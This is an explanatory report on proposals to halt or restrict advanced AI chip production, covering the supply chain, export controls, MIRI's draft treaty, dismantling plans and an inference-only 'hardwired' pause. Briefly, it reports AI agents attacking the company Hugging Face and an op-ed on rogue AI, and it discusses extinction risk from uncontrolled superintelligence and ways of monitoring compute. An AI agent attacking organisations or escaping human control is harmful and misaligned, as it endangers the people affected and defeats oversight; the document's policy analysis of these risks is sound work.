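# Could fear of AI lead the great powers to agree to shut down advanced chipmaking?

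## The chip supply chain and what shutting it down could mean

AI chips are processors specialised for training or running large AI models. Companies install them by the thousand in data centres, and developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, need very large numbers of them. Some people fear that superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, could kill everyone. Because few firms can make AI chips, these people propose to stop AI by shutting down the factories. The proposal raises the questions of whether fear could lead the United States, China and the chipmaking states to agree to a shutdown, and what a shutdown would achieve.

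Training a cutting-edge model with the methods of August 2025 took more than 100,000 chips running for months, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky and Soares, two prominent advocates of halting AI development, write that one H100, a common chip from the American firm Nvidia, cost around $30,000 and drew roughly as much power as an average American home. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, the research institute Epoch AI estimated the world's stock of AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s in May 2026.

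### From design to data centre

Nvidia, a California company, designs most AI chips. It holds over 80% of the market, according to *The AI Weekly* (2026), a research note from the bank MUFG. Its American competitors include Google, Amazon and AMD. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing power at the end of 2025 than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, mainly because of the chips it designs itself, called TPUs. A ban would have to define a category of chip, because if only one firm's products were banned, the others could fill the gap.

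A chip factory, or "fab", prints a chip's design onto a thin disc of silicon called a wafer. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light (EUV lithography), and only the Dutch firm ASML sells the machines that print with it. Each machine is the size of a school bus, weighs 200 tons and costs hundreds of millions of dollars. ASML buys its optics from Zeiss in Germany, and in *Building the Pause Button* the campaign group PauseAI thinks it likely that no other company could produce them. PauseAI also reports that ASML's machines have remote kill switches, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan.

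Japan supplies materials to the chip industry. Shin-Etsu and Sumco make silicon wafers there, and the German company Siltronic makes them too. Japanese firms also dominate photoresist, the light-sensitive coating that takes the printed pattern, although the American company DuPont also makes it. Because each material has several suppliers, Japan has less control over them than the Netherlands has over EUV machines.

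TSMC, a Taiwanese company that manufactures chips other companies design, does about 90% of the world's leading-edge fabrication, meaning chipmaking at the most advanced generations, Epoch AI estimates. Its share of the whole contract-chipmaking market was 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Counterpoint Research separately estimates TSMC's share at 73% and ranks Samsung of South Korea second and SMIC of China third. These market-wide figures include older and simpler chips, so the 90% figure is more relevant to AI.

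The number of plants to shut down may be even smaller than that figure suggests. Most AI chips are made with versions of TSMC's five-nanometre process, and probably only two or three plants support it, according to the notes to a draft treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The list of plants will change, since Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to a three-nanometre process.

A processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips packaged with the processor. Three firms make it in quantity. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18%. Samsung had only 15% a year earlier, so the ranking of firms can change quickly, but South Korea's lead has been steadier, with its two companies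 holding 79% of the market then and 83% now.

TSMC also handles packaging, the step that joins the processor and memory. Its CoWoS process places the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Ordinary packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains.

AI's share of each production step matters a great deal for any halt. In 2025 the four largest designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, bought over 90% of the world's HBM by value and, on Epoch's two estimates, between 80% and just over 90% of CoWoS packaging. They took only about 12% of advanced processor output, and the rest went into phones, personal computers, networking equipment and other products. A government could therefore stop AI chip production while leaving most leading-edge fabrication running, and inspectors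 would learn the most by checking memory and packaging. Fabs make the processor roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships, and packaging happens about eight weeks before. If a ban stopped only fabrication, new AI chips would keep arriving for about four months.

Finished chips go into data centres, most of which belong to American companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. MUFG puts the United States' share at about 75% and China's at 15%. China is building its own supply chain, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported that Huawei, the country's leading chip designer, does not expect to match Nvidia's H200, a chip from 2024, until late 2027.

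### Training and inference

Data centres use AI chips for training and inference. To train a model, a developer passes enormous quantities of text and other data through it and adjusts its billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Inference is the use of a finished model, for instance to answer a question or write a program. Training a frontier model ties up a very large cluster for months, whereas one copy of the finished model runs on far fewer chips. Companies still need a great many chips for inference because they run many copies at once.

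The same chips can usually both train AI models and run them, which is called inference. The H200 is widely used for both, so an ordinary ban on AI chips would restrict the use of today's models as well as the training of new ones. Inference can also advance AI, because a sufficiently capable model can do AI research or generate data for training its successor. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) points out that inspectors would have to rule out such uses even in data centres that only run existing models. Because inference takes relatively few chips, they would need to monitor nearly all the relevant clusters to be confident.

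### Four measures that share a name

Proposals to "shut down" AI chips can mean quite different things.

| Measure | New AI chips | Fabs | Chips already installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop all new AI chips | None | Continue with phone, computer and other chips | Need separate rules |
| Stop only training-capable chips | Inference-only chips continue | Continue, including for AI | Need separate rules |
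| Monitored production | Continue under inspection | Continue under inspection | Stay in use under inspection |
| Dismantling | None | The most advanced close | Governments remove them |

A production halt is an agreed stop to making some or all new AI chips, so the term covers only the top two rows. Stopping all new AI chips is the simplest option to state, but it would still require inspectors inside the fabs to confirm that the remaining output contained no AI chips. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is feasible because AI chips look different from other chips. They currently carry large amounts of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the arithmetic that AI models run on.

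Yet even though they are among the people most alarmed about AI, their own draft treaty lets chip production continue under monitoring, because the chips have large benefits in other uses. The treaty restricts AI research and development instead. Its notes include a ban on all new AI chips as a fallback, in case monitoring and preventing smuggling prove infeasible.

The other prominent scheme for monitored production is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, released in July 2026. The blogger Scott Alexander describes its chip rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Fabs, buyers and data centres would register with their governments and submit to inspection, and the chips would eventually carry cryptographic software that either Washington or Beijing could use to stop them working. Alexander guesses that these rules would add a few percent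 to the price of a chip. Plan A would let AI capabilities rise slowly under a common ceiling, whereas the draft treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence for decades.

A shutdown could cover only training-capable chips, those that a developer could practically use to train new frontier models. Chipmakers could then still produce inference-only chips, designed to run existing models and to be impractical for training. This would spare far more of the AI economy than a complete stop, but it is a real option only if inference-only chips can resist conversion to training.

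The most far-reaching option is to dismantle the supply chain. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026), AI researcher David Krueger argues for getting rid of both advanced chips and the factories that make them. Governments would compensate the companies, pay a premium to people who hand in unaccounted-for chips, and perhaps monitor former industry specialists to prevent anyone from secretly starting again. Krueger expects consumers to lose little except AI, since in his view phones and laptops have barely improved recently. He may be underestimating the disruption. According to Epoch's figures, nearly nine-tenths of advanced processor output goes to something other than the big four's AI chips. The makers of those products would have to turn to older fabs, which would need to find the capacity to supply them.

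### Why export controls are something else

The United States already restricts exports of AI chips, but it does so to deny them to a rival while production continues at home and among allies, not as a step towards a halt. Washington introduced the main rules in October 2022 and extended them in October 2023. They bar sales to China of chips above certain performance thresholds and also cover chipmaking equipment, notably ASML's EUV machines, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes.

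American controls on HBM changed who got the memory but did not reduce world production. Samsung alone shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers in December 2024, shortly before a new round of controls nearly closed that market. American designers were increasing production of chips that need more memory, and by the second half of 2025 they were buying nearly the entire supply. Their spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. The total number of AI chips kept growing over this period.

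Export controls are also easy for one government to relax. In December 2025 President Trump announced that American firms could sell high-end AI chips to China in exchange for 25% of the revenue. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, criticised the decision as a "pay-to-play scheme" in *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025). A halt, by contrast, would require American companies to stop making chips even for themselves, and each government would need evidence that the other had stopped. Export controls do not supply that evidence, because they include no way to check who uses a chip after the sale, or for what.

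The two instruments can still work together. Yudkowsky and Soares's draft treaty lets members sell chips and chipmaking equipment to one another but not to non-members, which gives other countries a reason to join.

### What would have to be true

A halt to advanced chipmaking that begins in fear has to meet four conditions. Leaders must become alarmed, rivals must agree, the halt must slow AI, and it must hold despite the states that refuse to cooperate.

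The alarm has to amount to desperate-risk perception, a government's belief that continuing AI development is likely enough to destroy it that great sacrifices become acceptable. The belief must extend to the government's own AI projects, because a leader who fears only that a rival will build superintelligence first has a reason to speed up. Yudkowsky and Soares expect cheating mainly from governments that see a superintelligence of their own as a strategic asset. The government need not be certain of the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, asks how governments should respond even if the chance of human extinction were "only" 10%. The draft concedes that the political will for such an agreement does not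 yet exist.

Reaching an agreement is a separate problem, because two frightened governments may each prefer that the other stop. PauseAI gives the usual explanation, which is that neglecting safety endangers the whole world, while the country that speeds ahead keeps the benefit. The United States and China would also need Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Japan and Germany to agree, or at least enough of them to shut down the supply chain. Krueger thinks a deal between the two powers might lead the others to join, and he regards the United States as the main obstacle because it is so far ahead.

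Even if they all signed, the effect on AI would be uncertain, since chips are only one source of progress. Developers also improve algorithmic efficiency, so a given level of capability requires less computation each year, even without new chips. The installed chips would also remain. Twenty million H100-equivalents would be enough for 200 clusters of 100,000 H100s each, though the chips have many owners and are needed for much other work.

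The remaining condition concerns holdouts, the states that refuse the agreement, leave it or secretly break it. AI chips that a holdout has bought typically stay in service for only a few years, but a holdout with its own fabs can keep making new ones for many years. The draft treaty therefore restricts trade in chipmaking equipment more tightly than trade in chips.

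## The case for stopping all AI chip production

The idea of slowing AI by restricting chip factories, or fabs, is older than the systems that now alarm people. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, an essay written mostly in 2012, Gwern Branwen asked whether governments could delay a dangerous technology by regulating fabs. Moore's law is the long-running trend of chips holding more transistors and computing getting cheaper. He was concerned about brain emulation, which means copying a human brain into software and would need enormous computing power. He thought AI designed from scratch might need far less if someone found clever enough algorithms, so slower progress in chips would mainly delay emulation. Developers have since built today's AI by spending heavily on hardware, so his reasoning about fabs now applies to it as well.

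### Why fabs and not research

Branwen considered ending Moore's law by stopping research or by eliminating fabs. If all research stopped, chipmakers would soon use up the remaining savings in their existing processes. If the fabs disappeared while research went on, the new knowledge would be "sterile", because people could make chips only by hand in small batches. He chose to target fabs because there were so few. Fewer than 14 companies did most of the world's chip manufacturing, and the number shrank as the technology advanced. Twenty manufacturers could make chips at 130 nanometres, but only five could at 20 to 22. Cost explains much of the decline. A new fab cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, and TSMC was planning one for 2015 at more than $26 billion, roughly what the Manhattan Project cost in 2012 dollars.

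Regulation might push chipmaking into smaller, scattered plants instead of stopping it. Branwen expected that this move alone would raise prices and slow progress, since large plants are cheaper to run and improve with experience. He also collected examples of how easily accidents disrupt this kind of manufacturing. In December 2010, a voltage drop lasting less than a tenth of a second at one Toshiba plant cut world output of flash memory by 7.5%. In 2011, floods in Thailand hit a region with about a quarter of the world's hard-drive capacity. Hard-drive prices took roughly two years to return to their earlier level, and they did not then catch up with the old trend. The floods may not be the only cause, because the industry was also merging into three companies, and weaker competition could have kept prices up.

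His main precedent was nuclear weapons. By his count, only eight countries had them 67 years after Hiroshima, far fewer than early forecasters had expected. He concluded that governments can suppress the most advanced technology more easily than simple designs that are decades old. North Korea can build a few crude bombs, but to match the pace of Moore's law it would have to keep doubling their number or their power. A country that defied a ban to continue Moore's law would likewise have to keep building better fabs, each more expensive than the last.

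Branwen was much less hopeful about politics and called the chance that China would join such a plan "remote". He argued that the Chinese government's main mandate was economic growth, that its chip companies would become rich enough to defend themselves, and that it saw international agreements as tools of a system biased against it. He thought it also felt entitled to do whatever the West had done while developing. More speculatively, he suspected that people in China felt little anxiety about intelligent machines, and he saw no reason for Beijing to accept costs that were "so concrete and near" without that anxiety. He was extrapolating from the China of 2012 and expected some of these attitudes to soften before 2040. He also declined to argue that slowing progress in chips would be good, because slower economic growth keeps people in poverty, which causes deaths.

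### The proposals of 2026

The AI researcher David Krueger took the argument to a mass audience in January 2026 with an op-ed in USA Today. According to a market-news summary, AllMind's *No, AI isn't inevitable. We should stop it while we can*, he called for an end to the production of advanced AI chips and named TSMC and ASML as the critical companies. He also urged governments to ban or restrict data centre construction and to negotiate international agreements by the end of the year. He warned of extinction and blamed the pursuit of superintelligence for large-scale job cuts. In April he went further and proposed dismantling the whole supply chain.

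In February, Itay Knaan Harpaz, a technology executive, made a narrower proposal to halt all production and sale of new AI chips bound for data centres that train models. Governments would enforce the halt through export controls on EUV machines and agreements with chipmakers. Because most AI chips can do both training and inference, his rule would in practice stop nearly all new AI chips for data centres. Companies could keep using chips already installed to serve customers. Harpaz accepts that the halt would cost trillions of dollars and disrupt weather modelling, medical imaging and other work that uses the same hardware.

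Harpaz assumes that AI could cause human extinction and asks what could prevent it, so his argument is for readers who already fear that outcome. From there, he and Krueger rely on much the same premises, some better supported than others.

### Software spreads and fabs do not

Advocates of a halt often compare AI chips to enriched uranium. *Bring “Ban faster SIMD semiconductors” into the Overton window* gives the fullest version of the argument. (SIMD chips, which include AI chips, carry out the same operation on many pieces of data at once.) Research took less than a tenth of the Manhattan Project's budget, and a clever student can now work out the physics of a simple bomb. The hard part is producing the fissile material, which takes thousands of specialists across many industries, so governments focus on controlling the material. They see AI as similar. The basic design of a language model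 "fits on a napkin", and even if 99% of researchers obeyed a ban, the other 1% could still cause a catastrophe. Chipmaking would be easier to stop because it depends on hundreds of thousands of people in companies whose assets a government can seize.

Krueger adds that no single TSMC employee knows how to make an advanced chip, because the skill is spread across the company's team. He believes this is why Chinese industrial espionage has succeeded in other industries but not in chipmaking. An essay in the magazine Persuasion concludes that countries could monitor and enforce a ban on superintelligence, since Western countries and like-minded democracies control the narrow chip supply chain.

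The advocates argue for this premise in detail, and the concentration of the industry supports it. But the comparison with uranium is imperfect, because the computation needed for a given level of AI capability keeps falling, while a bomb of a given design always needs about the same amount of fissile material.

They also disagree about how hopeless it is to control research. In their supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that only hundreds or low thousands of people have the skills to improve AI algorithms, though they say the number could be much higher. They think a legal ban would deter almost all of them, and they point to the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists voluntarily banned certain genetic experiments. The few who carried on would have to work illegally and without their best colleagues. If that is right, governments could control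 both chips and ideas, though chips would be easier.

### Open models catch up with closed ones

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and anyone with enough chips can then run or modify the model. Harpaz estimates that these open models trail the best closed ones by a few months to a year and a half. He cites two estimates from Epoch AI, one of about three months, based on an index of capabilities, and an older one of about 15 months, based on training computation. He concludes that even perfect safety work at the leading companies would protect the world only until an open model reached the same level. Theft could shorten the delay further. Harpaz cites an analysis in which the think tank RAND found that no leading AI company was close to being able to defend its weights against the most capable states.

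The lag is well supported, but it justifies a chip halt only with further assumptions. Companies choose to publish open models, and governments could forbid that, although a ban would also need international agreement to have much effect. Nor would halting chip production stop people from running a dangerous model that was already public on the chips they had. Open models are therefore a much stronger reason to halt production before anyone trains a dangerous model than afterwards.

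### Watching factories instead of people

Krueger presents the removal of advanced chips as a way to avoid choosing between a government that spies on everything people do and a world in which terrorists can use AI to make biological weapons. He thinks *The AI Doc*, a documentary that reached American cinemas in 2026, left its audience with that choice. If the advanced chips and the fabs were gone, governments would have little reason to watch how ordinary people use their computers. He thinks monitoring former chip-industry specialists would be nothing like mass surveillance.

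In Harpaz's version of the case, inspectors could verify a halt to chip production but not a limit on how people use chips. He thinks a data centre is easy to hide but a fab is hard to hide, since a modern fab costs over $20 billion, takes years to build and needs ASML's machines. A reader asked how hard it would be to hide a training run spread over many sites, but this gave him no reason to change his mind, because he had never claimed that anyone could police such runs.

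Yudkowsky and Soares are more confident that large data centres can be detected. A large one uses as much power as a small city, gives off distinctive heat and is visible from orbit. A government could put one inside a mountain and run it on diesel generators, but they roughly calculate that even 10,000 advanced chips would need about one tanker truck of fuel a day, and 200,000 would need 20. If they are right, governments could monitor the use of chips as well as their production, which would remove one of Harpaz's reasons for insisting on a halt. But their confidence depends on frontier training continuing to need more than 100,000 chips. Nobody can promise that it will, so there is still some case for a halt.

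Chip controls also involve some surveillance. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) treats production caps as one of eleven tools. Others include a global registry of chips, identity checks on buyers and hardware that blocks training runs above a set size. Most of these rules would fall on companies, but high-end chips become affordable to hobbyists as they age, so a thorough system might eventually reach machines in people's homes. Krueger's claim that his plan spares the public is convincing for new chips, which come from a handful of plants, but less certain for old ones, which governments would first have to find.

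### The cost of waiting

Harpaz believes that the economic damage and political difficulty of stopping are growing exponentially, and that a halt could become politically impossible within a few years. He estimates that a halt in 2023 would have cost investors tens of billions of dollars. By early 2026, seven technology companies, all heavily committed to AI, made up 34% of the S&P 500. AI investment contributed 20% to 40% of American economic growth in 2025. Harpaz expects that stopping now would cause a severe market correction and probably a recession, but that the United States would survive.

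His figures show that AI has become a large part of the American economy. They do not measure what a halt would cost, because a fall in share prices is not the same as lost output and the installed chips would keep working. Investors sold chip shares in September 2026 after the heads of several AI companies called for slower development. Nvidia's shares fell 3% the following Monday, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). An analyst told the paper that a pause in training would not slow the AI companies' growth much, since they could keep selling access to current models. A production halt would hurt chipmakers far more than a training pause, because it would remove their fastest-growing product.

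A reader replied to Harpaz that popular concern about wages was increasing, which could make a halt politically easier even as it became more expensive. Harpaz assumes instead that voters and politicians will mainly weigh the damage to their savings.

Krueger and MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, also argue that delay would make a halt easier to evade. Each year adds more chips for inspectors to find, spreads the knowledge of how to make them and makes publicly available models more powerful. Krueger worries that governments would then be tempted to build the dangerous system themselves, or to spy on people to make sure nobody was using the remaining chips. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore advise governments to begin tracking AI chips internationally even if they are not yet convinced of the danger. Their argument is a good one, because tracking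 costs little compared with a halt and would help with almost any later agreement.

### How governments would come to agree

Yudkowsky and Soares consider it essential that leaders take the danger personally. They think even an imperfect ban could work if leaders understood that pushing ahead would kill them and their families. Such leaders would see a secret superintelligence project as "a global suicide button" and have no reason to cheat.

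This explains why a government convinced of the danger would keep an agreement, but it explains less fully how a government would become convinced. The conviction would also have to be very strong. A leader who thought that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, but might instead win a war that was otherwise lost, could still gamble on it. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that belief does not guarantee restraint, noting that some prominent scientists and technology executives have called the destruction of humanity acceptable for the sake of progress.

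An accident could make the danger concrete. Krueger has tried to use real incidents this way. Krueger's Fortune op-ed *Rogue AI is already here* (2026) opens with a software engineer who had just rejected code from an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks with little supervision. Branwen had expected hardly anyone to change their mind until an AI had done harm. Even then, he was unsure that people could coordinate, since the taboo against nuclear weapons use took decades to form. Events in 2026 partly support his view. After AI agents attacked the company Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace. The American and Chinese governments still refused to slow AI through regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

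Krueger is also counting on the public. He founded a nonprofit called Evitable, which he describes in *AI is not inevitable* as "a bold bet that society will reject AI". On the American left, The Progressive's *We Must Rise To Meet the AI Threat* (2026) argues that ordinary citizens have power over AI hardware because voters can influence the land, permits, water and grid connections that data centres need. It calls for a moratorium on new capacity for training the largest models until there are enforceable standards, which is much less than a halt to chipmaking.

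After the American midterm elections, Krueger (2026) argued in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that voters wanted a pause on AI itself and that targeting chips was the way to get one. He may be reading too much into the vote. Someone who opposes a local data centre because of its water use may not want to close fabs in Taiwan. Local opposition is also aimed at data centres in the United States, so it would have to become national policy before it affected chip production.

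Voters could not put the same pressure on Beijing, but Harpaz expects China's leaders to act out of self-interest. He argues that the Communist Party's priority is to stay in power and that it has already restrained large technology companies that seemed to threaten its control, so it should fear a superintelligence that nobody can control. He adds that China is behind in AI chips and would benefit if everyone stopped while the gap is still manageable. But if Chinese leaders expect to catch up, they would see a freeze as a way to make their inferiority permanent, much as Branwen feared. Harpaz claims only that Washington should try to negotiate before it concludes that China would refuse.

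Advocates also want a plan ready for when politicians become willing to act. *Bring “Ban faster SIMD semiconductors” into the Overton window*, named for the range of policies that people regard as acceptable at a given time, urges readers to talk about a chip ban now, so that regulators who decide that "something must be done" will already have heard of one. Al Ramiah and colleagues set out what a pause would require once the political will exists, without assuming that it already does. MIRI already has its draft agreement. The plans are least developed on how a halt would end. Harpaz admits that he is far surer of the need to stop than of the conditions for starting again, and a government may hesitate to accept a halt with no agreed end.

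### What an unprepared government might do

Krueger's last argument is that governments could do something much worse than shut down fabs. If the risks emerge slowly while dangerous AI gets cheaper to build, he expects governments to gradually increase their control until they reach mass surveillance. If the risks emerge suddenly, in what he calls an "AI Chernobyl" that leaves many people dead, governments might try to contain AI by any means available. They might bomb data centres and perhaps start a third world war. He notes that this idea is no longer fringe. When Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that countries should be willing to use bombing to stop superintelligence, few people agreed. A few years later Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, co-wrote a paper arguing that countries might go to war over it.

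Branwen thought the opposite about the use of force. In the early Cold War, the United States was the only nuclear power and knew that Stalin wanted the bomb, but it did not attack to stop him. Branwen considered the case for attacking chip fabs weaker in every respect, so he predicted with nearly 100% confidence that no country would ever do so to delay AI. His precedent fits Krueger's slow scenario better than the sudden one, because in the late 1940s no Soviet bomb had yet killed anyone. After a disaster with many deaths, leaders would be under far more pressure to act within days. They could order an air strike in hours, but would need much longer to agree on inspections and get inspectors into fabs in Taiwan and South Korea. If they began planning only after the disaster, force might be their only quick option.

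## The case for stopping only some chips

If governments stopped all AI chip production, people would gradually lose the AI they already use, because AI chips typically last only a few years. Several proposals are meant to keep existing AI available while preventing the training of more dangerous models. One is to monitor how people use chips, another is to sell chips only to countries that regulate AI, and the newest is to change what the chips can do.

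### MIRI's monitored production

MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let factories keep making AI chips but would restrict large-scale training. MIRI sets the limits in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The upper limit is about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so developers could not train a new model with as much computation as V3. They could keep using older models that exceeded the limit, but could use no more than 10²³ FLOP to train them further.

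Anyone with a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. The threshold also fits the training limits. Working at half their maximum speed with 8-bit numbers, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would reach the lower limit in about a week but need two years to reach the upper one.

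Article VI of the draft covers new chips. A new international organisation, the Coalition Technical Body, would coordinate monitoring. Inspectors would start at the factories that make the processors and high-bandwidth memory, and follow the parts through testing, packaging and assembly. They would then track each sale and transfer until the chips reached a declared data centre, where other inspectors would check how the owner used them.

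If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until they could. The agreement therefore already includes a production halt, but it applies factory by factory. A factory that closed or switched to other products would leave the system once inspectors had overseen the change.

The rules on sales depend on the product and the buyer. Members could normally sell AI chips to one another, with each sale tracked. They could trade other advanced chips freely, which spares the phone and computer industries. Sales of chipmaking equipment would need the consensus of the Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could block a sale. The United States could therefore keep EUV machines out of China even after China had joined. By default, members would refuse to sell AI chips, or the equipment to make them, to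 countries outside the agreement. They would need authorisation to sell those countries other advanced chips.

The council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. MIRI wants enough production to replace ageing chips and allow modest growth, but not enough for a government to stockpile chips, leave the agreement and quickly train a superintelligence.

If monitoring chip production fails, MIRI's fallback is a complete ban on new AI chips. According to the notes to an earlier draft, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, a ban would prevent anyone from diverting new chips to forbidden projects, but the world would also lose everything those chips could have done outside AI research and development. The notes include no test for deciding when monitoring has failed.

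A production ban is also a poor fallback for the most likely failure in monitoring. Tracking new production looks considerably easier than tracking chips that companies have already sold, according to *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. If monitoring failed, it would probably fail first for the chips already sold. A ban would stop new chips from adding to the problem but would not find the missing ones.

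MIRI acknowledges that leaving chips in place is risky, because a government that broke the agreement could start training almost at once. If governments scrapped the chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them, which would give others much longer to intervene. MIRI still prefers to keep the chips, and is optimistic that strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules would be enough.

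### Chips only for states that comply

The Secure Chips Agreement would use access to chips as a reward for regulating AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation an IAEA for AI an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) models it on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries have given up the right to nuclear weapons. Each country would first regulate its own frontier developers, for example by requiring risk assessments, approval before training and reports on how data centres use their chips. An international agency would then certify the country's rules. Countries without a certificate could not import advanced chips.

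This plan builds on existing export controls, so governments could start without an agreement to halt anything. Many countries want advanced chips and cannot make them, which gives them a strong reason to comply. But an import ban would put less pressure on China, which makes some AI chips of its own, and none on the United States, which leads the group that would withhold the chips. Belfield also suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models together in a single large project, which would do little to reassure a Chinese government that feared an American superintelligence.

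Belfield's scheme is therefore better suited to keeping other countries from joining a race than to ending one between the two leaders. It could still support a halt, for instance by using the same certificate to decide which countries receive inference-only chips. MIRI's earlier treaty text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a stricter version of the idea. It allows only members to own or operate the AI chips and chipmaking capacity that need international supervision.

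### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions published a working paper proposing a "hardwired" pause. Chipmakers would stop making chips that can train AI models and instead make chips that can only run them. Two of the researchers, the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday and the Berkeley statistician William Fithian, explained to Nautilus that frontier developers would stop training new models for perhaps ten years, while the public went on using the existing ones.

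Holliday and Fithian also made the case in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA*, a newspaper column that they wrote with the Berkeley economist Barry Eichengreen and that Mint published in English. The three argue that a global pause on frontier training is feasible and sustainable, but they leave it to policymakers to decide whether to have one.

The Berkeley plan differs from MIRI's mainly in building the restriction into new chips. MIRI would allow new general-purpose AI chips and have inspectors check indefinitely that nobody used them for forbidden training. Under the Berkeley plan, the number of chips that need close watching would fall as old ones went out of use. That advantage depends on whether engineers can make a chip that runs models well but trains them badly.

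### What training needs and inference does not

To answer a question, a chip turns the text into numbers and multiplies them by the model's tables of weights, one layer after another, until it predicts the next word or part of a word. Engineers call this a forward pass. The chip doesn't change the weights, and it can discard most of its intermediate results as it goes.

Training also begins with a forward pass, but the chip has to keep many of the intermediate results. It then compares the model's prediction with the correct answer. In the backward pass, it works from the last layer to the first, calculating how a small change in each weight would affect the error. These results are called gradients. The chip uses them to adjust the weights, then repeats the cycle with new data.

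The backward pass takes most of the computation in training. For a model with N weights, a standard approximation is 2N operations for each piece of text in the forward pass and 4N in the backward pass. Training therefore takes about 6N operations for each piece of text, compared with 2N for inference. Training also needs far more memory. A common training method stores about 16 bytes for each weight, including the gradient and a running record of past adjustments, whereas inference can use one byte or less.

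Chips in a training cluster must also communicate constantly, because each processes part of the data and they have to combine their results before the next step can begin. Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains that training a model with a trillion weights can require tens of thousands of chips communicating as one system. Inference needs much less coordination, since separate groups of chips can answer separate questions.

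A designer could exploit any of these differences by giving an inference-only chip permanent weights, too little memory for training, or slow connections to other chips. Removing the arithmetic for the backward pass would be harder, because that pass mostly uses the same matrix multiplications as the forward pass. MIRI's proposed agreement would let inspectors place similar limits on ordinary chips, restricting the speed of connections between them or the rate at which they calculate, to separate permitted inference from forbidden training.

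Holliday claims only that inference-only chips would not be practically useful for training, even in large numbers. How bad at training they would have to be depends on how many exist. Fithian estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model, on more than 100,000 chips over four to six months. If inference-only chips trained models a tenth as fast as those chips, a million could do the same job in the same time. The world already has the computing power of about 20 million H100s, and companies would go on adding inference-only chips for ten years, so a tenfold slowdown would be much too small. With a thousandfold slowdown, the job would take 100 million chips, which would be very hard to gather and conceal.

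### Limiting a chip to approved models

The surest way to limit a chip to one model is to build the model's weights into the silicon. The Berkeley authors list such model-specific chips among those that factories could make during the pause. Holliday adds that governments could require the chips to run only models that have passed safety standards.

A Toronto company, Taalas, already makes a chip of this sort. AI Central's *Hardwired* describes the company's HC1, which permanently contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with 8 billion weights. Ordinary AI chips use about 90% of their energy moving data, largely because they keep fetching weights from memory. In the HC1, the circuits that store the weights also do the multiplication. Taalas claims that the chip produces about 17,000 tokens (words or parts of words) a second for a single user, 74 times as many as Nvidia's H200, and that the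 whole card uses about 200 watts. No independent tests of these figures have been published.

Chinese researchers are pursuing the same idea. *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), co-written by staff of the Chinese chip company Cambricon, proposes hardwired chips to reduce the growing energy use of inference. Companies in both the West and China therefore have a commercial reason to develop this hardware, whatever they think of a pause.

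The HC1 demonstrates the approach only for a small model, but the pause would have to work for the much larger frontier models that companies now run on large groups of Nvidia chips. At the same density, a model with a trillion weights would fill about 125 HC1 chips, which would have to work together. A more advanced process than the six-nanometre TSMC process Taalas uses could reduce that number.

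Fast turnover in frontier models has also held back demand for hardwired chips, because a company that buys one cannot load next year's model onto it. Eichengreen and colleagues expect a pause to make such chips more attractive, because the approved models would stay current for years. This is a strength of the plan, since the pause would help create a market for the hardware the plan needs.

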